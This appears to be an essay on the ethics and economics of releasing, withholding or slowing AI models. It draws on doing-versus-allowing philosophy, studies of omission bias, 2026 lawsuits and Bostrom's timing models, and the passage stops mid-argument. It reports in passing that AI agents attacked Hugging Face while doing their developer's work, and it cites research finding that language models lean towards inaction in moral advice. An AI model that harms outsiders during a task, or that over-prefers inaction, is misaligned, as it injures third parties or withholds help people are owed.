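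Jonathan Bennett's test counts the ways a person could have behaved. The person does harm if most of them would have avoided it, and allows harm if most would have led to it. For example, someone who watches a swimmer drown allows the death, because the swimmer would also have drowned after almost anything else the onlooker could have done. Pushing a man into the river counts as doing harm, since almost any other action would have left him dry. Bennett concluded that the distinction has no moral weight of its own, because the number of alternatives hardly seems to matter. He thought we object more to killing than to letting die because killing is usually easier to avoid. Launching a finished model is easy, so if effort is what matters, Larch's only real excuse for holding back is the danger of the launch.

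The best-known counterexample to Bennett's test is an assassin called Sassan, who shoots a man while a second assassin stands ready to shoot if he hesitates. Most of the things Sassan could have done would have ended in the same death, so under the test he merely allowed it, even though he pulled the trigger. Woollard blames the assumption that a person does harm only if their behaviour makes the difference to whether it occurs. A company that causes harm by releasing a dangerous model still does that harm, rather than merely allowing it, even if rivals would have released one anyway. The rivals' plans do, however, affect what the company would achieve by holding back.

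Woollard's own defence of the distinction between doing and allowing harm, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, builds on Foot and Quinn. She asks whether a person's behaviour is part of the chain that leads to the harm or only a condition for it. The fact that someone pushed a boulder can be a link in such a chain, but the fact that nobody lowered a rope usually can't. If an unbroken chain of such links runs from your behaviour to another person's body or belongings, you have done harm and imposed on what is theirs. A duty to rescue imposes on you instead, because it requires you to use your body or belongings for someone else. Woollard argues that nothing is truly ours unless we are protected from both kinds of imposition, so morality must forbid us to do harm and leave us some freedom to allow it.

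This gives a reason that Quinn's argument lacked for singling out harmful acts. But a review, *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), objects that Woollard's account seems to miss some clear cases of doing harm. Her reasoning also seems stronger for people than for companies, because a company that must release a model loses some control over a product, not part of itself, as a person who must give up a kidney does.

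### Withdrawing aid and blocking a rescuer

Refusing to start a treatment and stopping one can have the same result. The American Medical Association's policy, which Rachels quotes in *Killing and letting die*, condemned mercy killing but let doctors "cease or omit treatment" for a dying patient. According to Bronner's *Two Ways to Kill a Patient* (2018), the standard view is that a doctor who withdraws such treatment allows the patient to die. But switching off a machine is an act, so this view needs some explanation.

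In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993), Jeff McMahan argues that withdrawing aid can be either killing or letting die. Someone who never gives aid lets the victim die. According to McMahan, someone who withdraws aid also lets the victim die if they provided the aid themselves and it either still requires something from them or hasn't yet started to work. Otherwise, withdrawing it is killing.

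Suppose someone jumps from a burning building and a firefighter puts a net underneath. If the jumper's enemy pulls the net away and the jumper dies, the enemy has killed him, because the net wasn't the enemy's to remove. If the firefighter had moved the net to catch five other people before the jumper landed, he would have let the jumper die, because the net was his own aid and hadn't yet broken the fall. McMahan's test also covers a man who learns that his accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to give a tenth of the man's income to a starving village. If the man phones to stop the payment, he lets the villagers die, even though phoning is an act.

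Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think McMahan's test is circular. *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005) points out that he counts aid as still requiring something from its provider if it uses the provider's resources. But your resources are the ones you are entitled to use. Persson and Savulescu suspect that he calls these withdrawals "letting die" because he already thinks they are permissible. On their own test, you let something happen only if it would have happened had you made no decision. By this test, disconnecting a patient causes the death, whoever owns the machine. They don't conclude that disconnecting the patient is wrong, and they think it absurd that a doctor might be forbidden to withdraw a treatment that the doctor was free never to start.

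They also describe a patient whose body has adapted so completely to a drug that stopping it would kill him through shock before his disease could. Withdrawing the drug would create a new cause of death, which is a problem for the idea that taking back your own help merely returns people to where they were.

A further possibility is that someone prevents another person from helping. Imagine that a swimmer is about to dive in after a drowning child and a bystander holds her back. The bystander didn't put the child in the water, but he did more than stand and watch. Some philosophers think neither "doing" nor "allowing" describes such interference well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports three versions of this view:

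- Matthew Hanser calls it preventing people from being saved. He thinks it is morally equivalent to allowing harm unless the victim needed something that didn't belong to the person who interfered.
- Timothy Hall thinks that removing protection amounts to denying someone a resource, and that its morality depends largely on who has a right to that resource.
- Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland place removing a barrier between doing and allowing. A person must bear greater costs to avoid it than to avoid merely allowing harm, but smaller costs than to avoid doing harm.

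The bystander fares badly on Hanser's view, because the swimmer's strength was hers to use.

### Four decisions about an AI model

These philosophers developed their tests for cases about people in rivers, hospitals and burning buildings. The table applies the tests to four decisions about AI. The verdicts are this report's analysis, and none of the philosophers made them. In the first three decisions, the harm is the death of patients whom the model would have helped. In the fourth, it is what the victims of an attack suffer.

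| Decision | Foot | Quinn | Bennett | McMahan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company never releases its model | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| A company switches off a model that people rely on | Allows, by removing an obstacle | Does | Does | Allows, if the company was running the model itself |
| A government forbids others to release their models | Probably allows | Does | Does | Does |
| A company releases a model that a criminal misuses | Probably allows, by enabling | Does | Does, unless other tools would have served as well | No verdict, since nobody withdraws aid |

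The agreement about a model that is never released doesn't settle whether the company is to blame. In an interview with 3:16 AM, *on doing and allowing harm*, Woollard says that nobody is entitled to demand that she justify not running a charity marathon, even if she has good reason to run one. A finished model is a harder case. Elizabeth Anscombe's reply to Foot considers a doctor with a scarce drug that could save either one patient or five others. Anscombe thought the doctor could give it to the one without wronging anybody. But if the doctor gave it to nobody, all of them could complain, because the drug "was there, ready to supply human need".

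Larch's model also already exists, and reading one patient's scan doesn't use it up. Patients therefore have a fair claim to an explanation for its being withheld, which Larch can give if the model would endanger hospital networks. Giving the drug to one patient answers the complaint of those left out more fully than giving the model only to chosen partners would, because the drug is then gone, while Larch could still help everyone else.

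The tests give different results for withdrawal. Quinn's verdict may depend on how the company withdraws the model. Switching it off is an action, while letting its server contract run out looks more like a failure to act, though patients would notice no difference. McMahan's verdict depends on whose resources keep the model running. If Larch runs it on its own machines, Larch is taking back its own aid. If a hospital has bought a copy that works without Larch, and Larch disables it remotely, Larch resembles the enemy who pulls away the net.

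None of this fully accounts for reliance. Suppose the hospital dismissed its radiologists because the model did their work. Suddenly withdrawing the model would leave patients worse off than if it had never existed, much as stopping the drug newly endangers the patient who has adapted to it. Frances Kamm argues that letting someone die can be more acceptable than killing because the victim loses only what the agent's help would have provided. The hospital's patients would lose more than that, because they would also be without the radiologists they had before the model. A company in this position has a strong reason to give notice, or to keep the service going until hospitals can replace it, unless the danger that prompted the withdrawal is too urgent.

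In June 2026, Anthropic switched off its own models, but only because the government ordered it to. On McMahan's test, the officials were removing aid that someone else provided, so the government did any resulting harm to customers rather than merely allowed it. The order may still have been justified, but that depends on a danger the government never described in detail.

A ban on release resembles holding back the swimmer, but it is meant to protect other people. Kamm imagines a driver who is taking five people to hospital for an antidote to snake venom and can only get there in time by running over someone in the road. The driver mustn't do this, so a police officer who stops the car doesn't wrong the five passengers, even if they die. Similarly, a government has a much better defence for a ban if the release would have done serious harm to others. If the model was harmless, the ban is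 closer to holding back the swimmer.

Whether a company does harm when criminals misuse its model therefore matters to governments too. Foot wrote that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to prevent others from injuring them. A company that supplies the means for an attack neither inflicts the injury itself nor merely fails to prevent it. It contributes to the attack, but someone else decides to commit it, so Barry and Øverland's middle category seems to fit best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woollard's later work on driverless cars holds that the answer for people who design and use machines depends partly on norms that society hasn't yet established.

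If a model causes harm without anyone misusing it, the company has no criminal to share the blame with. Quinn describes a similar case in which you are on a train that is about to crush someone on the track. You could stop it but don't, because you want to reach your destination. He thinks you kill that person, since the train is acting on your behalf. An AI agent that breaks into a company while doing its developer's work resembles the train in some ways. The likeness is strongest if the developer notices the break-in and lets it continue for the sake of the result. OpenAI didn't want its agents to attack Hugging Face, so Quinn's reasoning doesn't apply neatly to that attack.

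A company may also discover the danger only after release. Jason Hanna discusses someone who put poison in a teapot this morning and can still warn the person who will drink from it. If she can either give the warning or save five strangers from drowning, it seems she must give the warning. But she may not run over an innocent person to deliver it in time. Her earlier act gives her a stronger duty to warn than a bystander has, but it doesn't entitle her to do new harm. By analogy, a developer that learns its model is helping attackers has more reason to stop it than an outsider does, but must still consider the people a sudden shutdown would injure.

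### Whether governments can use the distinction

Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005) that the distinction between acts and omissions doesn't excuse governments. Their example was the death penalty. Some economists had estimated that each execution deterred many murders, about eighteen in one study. If such estimates were right, Sunstein and Vermeule argued, a state that refused to execute murderers was choosing a policy under which more innocent people would die, and it couldn't defend itself by saying that other people committed those murders.

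Sunstein and Vermeule gave two reasons for treating governments differently from individuals. A private person can often stay out of other people's affairs, but a government always has some policy towards them. It decides what to forbid, what to permit and how much to spend on enforcement. Even when it leaves something alone, its laws determine who may do what to whom. They therefore doubted that the distinction between acts and omissions makes sense for governments, and thought it wouldn't matter morally if it did.

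Carol Steiker replied in *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required* (2005). She accepted that governments have special duties to protect people, but denied that this makes failing to deter a murder equivalent to carrying out an execution. An execution is a deliberate killing by the state, and if the punishment is unjustified, it is also a distinct kind of injustice. She warned that Sunstein and Vermeule's reasoning would commit them to other brutal or disproportionate punishments if those deterred enough crime. She also did not think they could rely on the idea that a moral prohibition gives way when enough lives are at stake, because that idea faces special difficulties when applied to state punishment.

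The factual premise was weak in any case. In 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that existing research couldn't show whether the death penalty raised murder rates, lowered them or had no effect. Sunstein and Vermeule had made their conclusion conditional on the evidence, so their moral argument could still be right, but the evidence doesn't support applying it to the death penalty.

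Their argument is more persuasive for AI regulation than for executions. Steiker's main objection is about deliberate killing and unjust punishment, and a government that bans or permits a model normally intends neither. It chooses between rules, and people may die under either one. Officials are partly responsible for a foreseeable attack if they left the industry alone when a rule would have prevented it, and for what a disease does to patients if they banned a model that would have helped.

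But it doesn't follow that a government should only count deaths. A ban stops particular people from using what they have made, and a permission may leave others exposed to danger. If some of these people have rights against such treatment, the government has to consider those rights as well as the totals. If inaction is no excuse, neither side can defend its preferred rule by saying that the government merely failed to act. The government still has to explain why its rule is better than the alternatives.

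### Risks that people haven't agreed to

The examples so far have mostly described certain deaths, but a developer usually faces probabilities. If Larch launches its model, it may expose people to attacks, and if it waits, they remain exposed to cancer. They didn't agree to either risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares going ahead with advanced AI to a risky operation on someone who will otherwise die. But a surgeon normally asks the patient first, and nobody can ask everyone a powerful AI system might affect.

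Quinn's argument about the body suggests that the difference between endangering someone and failing to protect them matters. If your body is yours, other people need a better reason to endanger it than that they will gain more than you lose. Someone who leaves you exposed to a disease may be failing to help you, but isn't sacrificing your safety for another person's benefit.

Critics can answer that a person has as much reason to fear one death as another. McMahan, at the end of the article in which he developed his test, found it hard to believe that how someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than a whole human life. Derek Parfit argued that we have no reason to leave a threat on its course merely because it is already heading for one group instead of another. Kamm replied by imagining a runaway trolley with five people on each track. If the direction of the threat didn't matter,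 a bystander would be free to turn the trolley, but turning it seems plainly wrong. So even people who think that large benefits can justify imposing a risk may object to imposing one when just as many people would die either way.

No one could live by a strict ban on imposing risks. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill point out that almost anything we do may cause unforeseeable harm in the distant future, so if doing harm is especially hard to justify, it seems we should do as little as possible. According to *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh, 2025), they argue that unforeseeable benefits would not cancel out these harms, because doing good has no special moral importance to match that of doing harm. To avoid this conclusion, Charlotte Unruh proposes that doing harm is harder to justify only when the behaviour increases someone's risk of harm, judged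 before anyone knows the outcome.

Under Unruh's condition, it matters how risk is distributed. Suppose Larch's early launch would lower the risk of dying from a missed tumour by 10 in a million, while attacks using the model would add a 2 in a million risk of death. If both figures applied to everyone, each person's overall risk of dying would fall by 8 in a million. On Unruh's view, the special objection to doing harm would then disappear, even though nobody had explicitly consented.

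Now suppose a million people live near hospitals that use the model and another million don't, and the attacks threaten both groups equally. The launch would prevent 10 deaths on average and cause 4, so it would still save 6 lives overall. But the second million people would face an added risk of death of 2 in a million and get nothing in return. They could object that Larch was making them less safe for other people's benefit. Larch could weaken that objection by offering the model to their hospitals, paying to protect their networks, or compensating them for any harm.

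Individual consent can't settle such a case. If everyone had a veto, one person could keep the scans from the million people who would benefit, even if all of them would accept the risk. Letting the company decide for everyone would leave the choice to a party that earns money from the launch. A legislature can decide on behalf of people who disagree, and those people can vote it out afterwards. That is weaker consent than a patient gives a surgeon, and it doesn't cover people in other countries, whose hospitals may be on the same networks.

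## Are people and institutions biased towards acting or towards holding back?

Both sides in the dispute about doing and allowing harm appeal to intuitions about particular cases, which may be unreliable. Psychologists call it omission bias when people judge a harmful act worse than an equally harmful failure to act, or avoid it more. A company with this bias might hold back a finished model that would do more good than harm. A government with this bias would tend to leave a dangerous industry alone, because banning it would require the government to act.

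### Experiments on harmful acts and omissions

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, told 53 undergraduates about a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents it completely, but its side effects kill some children, who aren't necessarily the ones the disease would have killed. The students said how many of these deaths the government should tolerate in a compulsory vaccination programme. Any number below 10 saves lives overall, yet 23% would tolerate none and another 57% gave answers between 1 and 8. When the vaccine could kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway, 47% accepted 9 deaths, compared with 9% in the first version.

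Some of these students may have objected to compulsion, but in a second experiment, 28 students set almost the same average limit for a child of their own (about 5.5 deaths in 10,000) as for a law covering all children (about 5.8). They accepted more deaths, about 7 in 10,000, if the vaccine sometimes failed to prevent the flu than if it killed through side effects. A vaccinated child is equally likely to die in either case, so the students must have cared about how the death came about.

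Missing information made them even more reluctant. In one version, 100 of every 10,000 children were susceptible to the side effects, but no available test could identify them. This didn't change the overall risk to any child whose status was unknown, but the average limit for their own child fell to about 4.4. The limit didn't change significantly when the unidentifiable children were instead at special risk from the flu. The students seem to have worried about missing information on harm they might cause, but not on harm they might fail to prevent. An AI company could make the same mistake by listing every unexplored way a launch might go wrong without doing the same for a delay.

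Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron studied moral blame in *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice* (1991). In their best-known story, a tennis player, John, has dinner with his opponent the night before a match. John knows the opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the salad dressing and wants him to fall ill. In one ending John recommends the dressing, and in the other he keeps quiet while the opponent orders it. Of 33 participants, 10 thought John behaved worse when he recommended the dressing, and the other 23 saw no difference.

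The result has held up fairly well. In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman repeated the experiment with 313 people, each of whom read only one ending. Those who read about the recommendation judged John more harshly, by a little under half a standard deviation. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis by Yeung, Yay and Feldman, combined 49 effects from 21 samples and found an average difference of 0.45 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.14 to 0.77, so the true average could be small or fairly large. The effect was weaker for decisions than for judgements of morality and blame, and some checks suggested publication bias against studies that found little effect. Language models may have the bias too. In a 2025 *PNAS* paper, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found a stronger preference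 for inaction in the models' moral advice than in people's.

There is less evidence about real decisions. For *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues sent a survey to 200 subscribers to a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Parents who refused the vaccine were more likely to show omission bias in hypothetical cases, even after the researchers allowed for how dangerous the parents thought it was. But readers of such a magazine are not typical parents. *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, by Connolly and Reb, argues that vaccination research has shown neither that people are generally reluctant to vaccinate nor that such reluctance would be a bias.

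### When people regret doing nothing

People's preference for leaving things alone can reverse after a bad outcome. In an example by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, one investor loses money by switching shares and another loses the same amount by deciding not to switch. Asked who would feel worse, 92% of people chose the one who had switched. For *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret* (2002), Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues had participants read about two football coaches who each lost a match, one after changing his team and the other after fielding the same players as before. Participants expected more regret from the coach who had made changes if the previous match had gone well or wasn't mentioned, but more from the other coach if it had been a defeat.

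After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI was in the position of a coach after a defeat. A training pause in June would have looked unusual, but by August carrying on as before would have been harder to explain. This makes action after an incident more likely, whether or not the action helps.

Goalkeepers seem to feel a similar pressure to act. *Action Bias Among Elite Soccer Goalkeepers* (Bar-Eli et al., 2007) examined 286 penalty kicks. The goalkeepers dived to one side about 94% of the time, although nearly 29% of the shots went to the middle. They saved a third of the penalties when they stayed in the centre, but only about one in seven or eight when they dived. The paper suggests that letting in a goal feels worse to a goalkeeper who stood still, because diving is the norm. But the goalkeepers stood still only 18 times, so a third is only six saves. If they stood still more often,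 kickers would presumably aim for the corners.

Feldman, Kutscher and Yay link many of these findings to normality, since people tend to regret or blame whatever departs from expected behaviour. What counts as normal depends on the job. Ritov and Baron mention an earlier experiment in which people preferred acting when the decision-maker held a position of responsibility. In an industry where companies launch new models every few months, a company may have to explain a delay more than a launch.

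### Whether the preference is an error

Ritov and Baron call the preference for omissions an error because it can go against the wishes of everyone at risk. Suppose you must either kill 5 people or let 10 die, with the victims chosen at random from the same population either way. Each member of the population is twice as likely to die if you do nothing, so each would want you to act. Killing may bring the decision-maker more regret than letting die, but Ritov and Baron argue that avoiding this regret is a selfish reason to let more people die.

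Their argument is compelling when a parent decides about vaccination, because the same child faces both risks. It also fits the version of the Larch example in which the launch lowers everyone's risk of dying by 8 in a million. It doesn't fit the version in which a million people face the attacks and get no scans, because those people wouldn't want Larch to launch. Holding back could therefore be a mistake in the first version and defensible in the second.

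Ritov and Baron accept that acts often deserve more suspicion than omissions, because people who cause harm usually know more about it, and intend it more, than people who fail to prevent it. But a board that has discussed the patients it will leave without scans can't claim it didn't know about them. A better reason for caution is that Larch has only estimates, made by people with a stake in the answer, while the students in these experiments knew the exact death rates. Distrusting those estimates isn't omission bias, as long as Larch is equally suspicious of its estimates of the harm from waiting.

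### Status quo bias and the pace of AI

Status quo bias is a preference for the present state of affairs merely because it is the present one. In 1988 William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser asked people how they would invest an inheritance, and more of them chose an option if the money was already invested that way. Doing nothing usually keeps things as they are, so status quo bias is easy to confuse with omission bias. Ritov and Baron separated the two by describing situations in which someone had to act to prevent a change. They found that people were reluctant to act, not attached to the status quo. The two biases can also conflict in decisions about AI, because a company has to keep training new models to maintain the present pace of progress, whereas a government can maintain it by doing nothing.

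In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a check for status quo bias. If someone thinks that increasing a quantity would be bad overall, and that decreasing it would be too, they should explain why neither change would be an improvement. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord had in mind people who opposed making humans more intelligent but didn't want to make them less intelligent either.

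For AI, the quantity could be the speed at which the most capable models improve. Suppose a minister says that halving it would be bad because cures would arrive later. If she thinks doubling it would be better, her position is consistent, though she has to justify accepting the dangers of going faster. If she thinks doubling it would also be bad, because safety research couldn't keep up, her view implies that the best pace is somewhere between half and twice the present one, but not that the present pace is best. To oppose even a 10% slowdown, she needs some reason to think that AI isn't already moving slightly too fast.

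The present pace of AI development results from the supply of chips, investors' money and competition between companies that don't bear most of the harm their models might do. Nobody chose it because it was best for humanity. It also keeps changing. If METR is right that Anthropic's rate of improvement doubled within a year, anyone who thought the pace was right both before and after must explain why the ideal pace doubled too. Faster progress in safety might explain this, but Amodei fears that safety is falling behind.

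Supporters of a slowdown have to answer the same kind of question. If a six-week delay is good, would six months be better? Someone who wants exactly six weeks should be able to say what the delay would accomplish, such as protecting a model's weights, and why waiting longer would add little.

Bostrom and Ord also devised a double reversal test. Suppose an earthquake damages chip factories and threatens to halve the pace of AI progress, but governments can make up the loss by lending companies spare computers. Suppose the minister approves of the loan, and the factories then recover. Unless someone takes the computers back, AI will advance faster than before the earthquake. If she would leave them where they are, she seems to think a faster pace is better after all. If she would take them back, she again has to explain why the old pace was better.

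Bostrom and Ord accept that there can be good answers. One is that change is disruptive. For instance, interrupting a training run wastes computer time, and a company that speeds up may hire people faster than it can train them. But this disruption mostly happens once, while the wrong pace does damage for as long as it lasts. Someone might also fear that any large change would have effects nobody can foresee. This is a weak reason to keep AI progress at its present pace, because fast progress also has unforeseen effects.

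Other replies concern what the test can detect. The minister might oppose a slowdown in her own country alone but support one that included its rivals. That isn't a sign of bias, because the two proposals have different consequences. She might also oppose both a ban on training, because it coerces developers, and a subsidy for it, because it spends taxpayers' money on something they never agreed to. The test applies to judgements about overall consequences, so it can't show that someone is biased if their objections are about rights.

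Jacob Nebel argued in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism About Value* (2015) that favouring the status quo can be rational. On one view he discusses, we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even if we could replace them with something slightly better. This might justify keeping an old building, but it hardly justifies keeping AI's current pace, because a pace is a rate of change. People who want to preserve existing jobs or institutions have more reason to slow whatever is changing them.

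### Revenue, rivals and blame

A company can make a bad decision without any psychological bias, because it doesn't bear all the consequences. Suppose that launching three months early would earn Larch $30 million and be worth another $40 million to patients, but would also carry a 1% chance of an attack that does $10 billion of damage to hospitals. The expected damage is $100 million, which exceeds the $70 million benefit, so the early launch is a bad idea overall. But if Larch is worth $1 billion, it can't pay for more damage than that, so its own expected loss is at most $10 million and the launch is profitable.

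Now suppose better safeguards cut the chance of an attack to 0.1%. The expected damage falls to $10 million, and launching early becomes a good idea. Larch's head of safety may still advise against it, because everyone will know who approved the launch if there is an attack, while no patient harmed by a delay will learn that the model would have found their tumour. An official who licenses AI models would have the same reason for caution, and critics have long said that it makes drug regulators too cautious.

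People judge a decision partly by what they learn afterwards. In one case from *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1995), participants preferred changing a production process to leaving it alone if they didn't know the outcome or knew that things had improved. But they judged the change more harshly than leaving the process alone when the decision-maker learned that the rejected option would have turned out even better. After a launch, everyone can see what the model does, but a decision to withhold it usually leaves no such record of what a launch would have done.

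The law can add to this imbalance. Ritov and Baron noted in 1990 that American courts held manufacturers liable for harm from the products they made, but not for harm from deciding not to make a product. In 1987 the only American maker of a combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus set aside 70% of the price to cover legal claims. Liability works less well against a disaster too large for the company to pay for, as with Larch. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in a November filing that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

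Competition gives companies a reason to release even when they are worried. In July 2026 senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They asked the US government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research. Staff don't always favour restraint, since those who own shares gain from a successful launch. Some who object strongly resign, as Jacob Coxon did from Anthropic in September. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) quotes his charge that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives". A resignation may draw attention to the danger, but it also removes someone who could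 have argued for caution inside the company.

### Lawsuits against a coordinated slowdown

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, mainly on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's essay. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable, and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

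Customers rarely sue over improvements that haven't been made yet. These plaintiffs object to competitors deciding together whether to slow down. According to Huamani, they accept that any company may slow down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) points out that they also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation. A court would have to decide whether publicly supporting an essay legally counts as an agreement.

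Amodei had anticipated this problem and, in the essay, asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one to begin work. The case was still going in November, when *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that the judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI from the other defendants. The ruling is procedural and doesn't show that the companies agreed to anything.

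Smaller companies have reasons to distrust a slowdown led by the largest ones. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, David Bellamy of the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models estimates that his institute's model is six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. An industry-wide freeze would preserve that gap. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, says a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of companies that already have the most computing power and money. Frosst and Bellamy also have businesses to protect, but a freeze would affect the leader and its challengers differently.

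### Lawsuits that seek a freeze

Other plaintiffs think the companies aren't slowing down enough. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June over alleged harm to children and misleading claims about ChatGPT's safety. On 28 September he asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing any new models without independent safeguards and approval. He argued that the defendants had publicly endorsed such an order and had "asked the government to tie them to the mast", according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. He was referring to Odysseus, whose crew tied him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

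Altman had called for the whole industry to slow down, but Florida's order would bind only OpenAI, which weakens this otherwise clever argument. OpenAI replied that it wanted rules for the entire industry and pointed to its September training pause. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, seeking financial penalties and a ban on developing self-improving models unless the company can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

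In the broadest case, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November. Athrappully reports that they want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model. They are suing under California's unfair competition law, arguing that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* adds that the nonprofits claim to have diverted resources from other work to deal with these threats. They cite the attack on Hugging Face and the companies' own warnings of catastrophe. A company's public warnings can therefore become evidence against it if it carries on, which gives its lawyers a reason to discourage such warnings.

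A court-ordered freeze would at least avoid the antitrust complaint, since the companies would be obeying a judge rather than making an agreement with one another. But American courts often describe the purpose of a pretrial order as preserving the status quo until they can decide the case, and it would be hard for the judge to say what the status quo is. The nonprofits' order would preserve the present level of AI capability but end the present pace of development.

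The nonprofits' proposal also wouldn't stop the whole industry. Cohere isn't a defendant, so it could keep improving its models and catch up, which partly answers Frosst's objection. Each of the five defendants could continue only up to the level of its own best model, so a defendant that was behind the other four when the order took effect would have to stay at that level.

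## How are the costs of waiting weighed against the risk of going ahead?

A delay, whether ordered by a court or chosen by a company, does more good than harm only if the disasters it prevents outweigh the benefits it postpones. A short delay is worthwhile if the reduction in the probability of disaster, multiplied by the harm the disaster would do, is greater than the benefit lost in the meantime.

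Suppose Larch has a new medical model that would save 500 lives a week, and its safety team wants six weeks to fix a fault that could lead to a disaster killing one million people. During the delay, 3,000 people would die whom the model would have saved. To make up for those deaths, the delay has to cut the probability of the disaster by at least 0.3 percentage points, because 0.3% of one million is 3,000. Reducing the risk from 1% to 0.6% would be enough, but reducing it from 1% to 0.8% wouldn't.

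The size of the risk matters less here than how much the delay would reduce it. Even a 10% chance of disaster wouldn't justify waiting if it would still be 10% after six weeks, because the 3,000 patients would die with no reduction in the risk. But if the chance were only 0.5% and six weeks' work would remove it completely, the delay would save 2,000 more lives on average than would be lost by waiting.

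The break-even point also depends heavily on the assumptions. If a competitor's model would save half of Larch's patients anyway, the delay leads to 1,500 deaths and has to cut the risk by only 0.15 percentage points. If the disaster would kill 10,000 people instead of a million, the delay would have to cut the risk by 30 points, which hardly any delay could do. Larch also knows some of these numbers much better than others. It could use a clinical trial to estimate how many lives its model would save, but nobody can observe a fall from 1% to 0.7% in the chance of something that has never happened.

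Larch can also apply the test one week at a time. Its engineers might fix the worst fault in the first week and achieve very little in the sixth. The company should stop waiting once another week would reduce the risk by less than 0.05 points, because that week's delay would lead to 500 deaths and prevent fewer.

### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI that far surpasses humans. Bostrom objects to comparing the building of such a system to Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette stays safe, whereas without superintelligence about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes.

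He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing risk of dying each day. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many more years in better health. The patient can wait for a more skilful surgeon, but the disease may kill them first.

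If a superintelligence could prevent all of those daily deaths from launch, a six-week delay would result in about 7.1 million deaths. Extinction would kill all 8 billion people now alive, so the delay would break even if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.09 percentage points. No existing system could do anything like this, so Anthropic's six-week delay in November did far less harm. But the calculation shows why Bostrom thinks even short delays need a justification.

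His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. He assumes the average person has 40 years left. In rich countries, a healthy person in their early twenties has about a 0.07% chance of dying in any year. If medicine could keep everyone's risk at that level, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, the average person can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97%.

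The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's remaining 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Bostrom also allows for life getting better. If each year after the launch were worth twice as much as a year now, that limit would rise to 67%.

These models take a person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist. Bostrom says so at the start and leaves the impersonal view for later work. In one copy of the paper, he writes that it "becomes clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence arrived reasonably soon. In the copy on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, he writes only that this "becomes plausible". The weaker wording is easier to defend because the result depends on medical advances that nobody has made yet.

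### How long to wait

In practice, people can also launch later, when the system may be safer. Bostrom therefore asks how long they should wait if safety work steadily reduces the risk. His answer needs four quantities:

- m₀ is the average person's chance of dying in a year before the launch. He sets it at 1/40, or 2.5%.
- m₁ is the same chance after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
- P is the probability that launching now would kill everyone.
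- k is the rate at which safety work reduces P. If k is 0.1, a year's work reduces P by about a tenth.

Consider what a person gains and loses by waiting slightly longer. Safety work reduces P at a rate of kP a year, and surviving the launch is worth 1/m₁ years of life, so this gains them kP/m₁ years for each year of waiting. They also get to live through the waiting time itself, which adds one year per year. But they may die before the launch, at a rate of m₀ a year, and then they lose the (1 − P)/m₁ years that it would have given them on average. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

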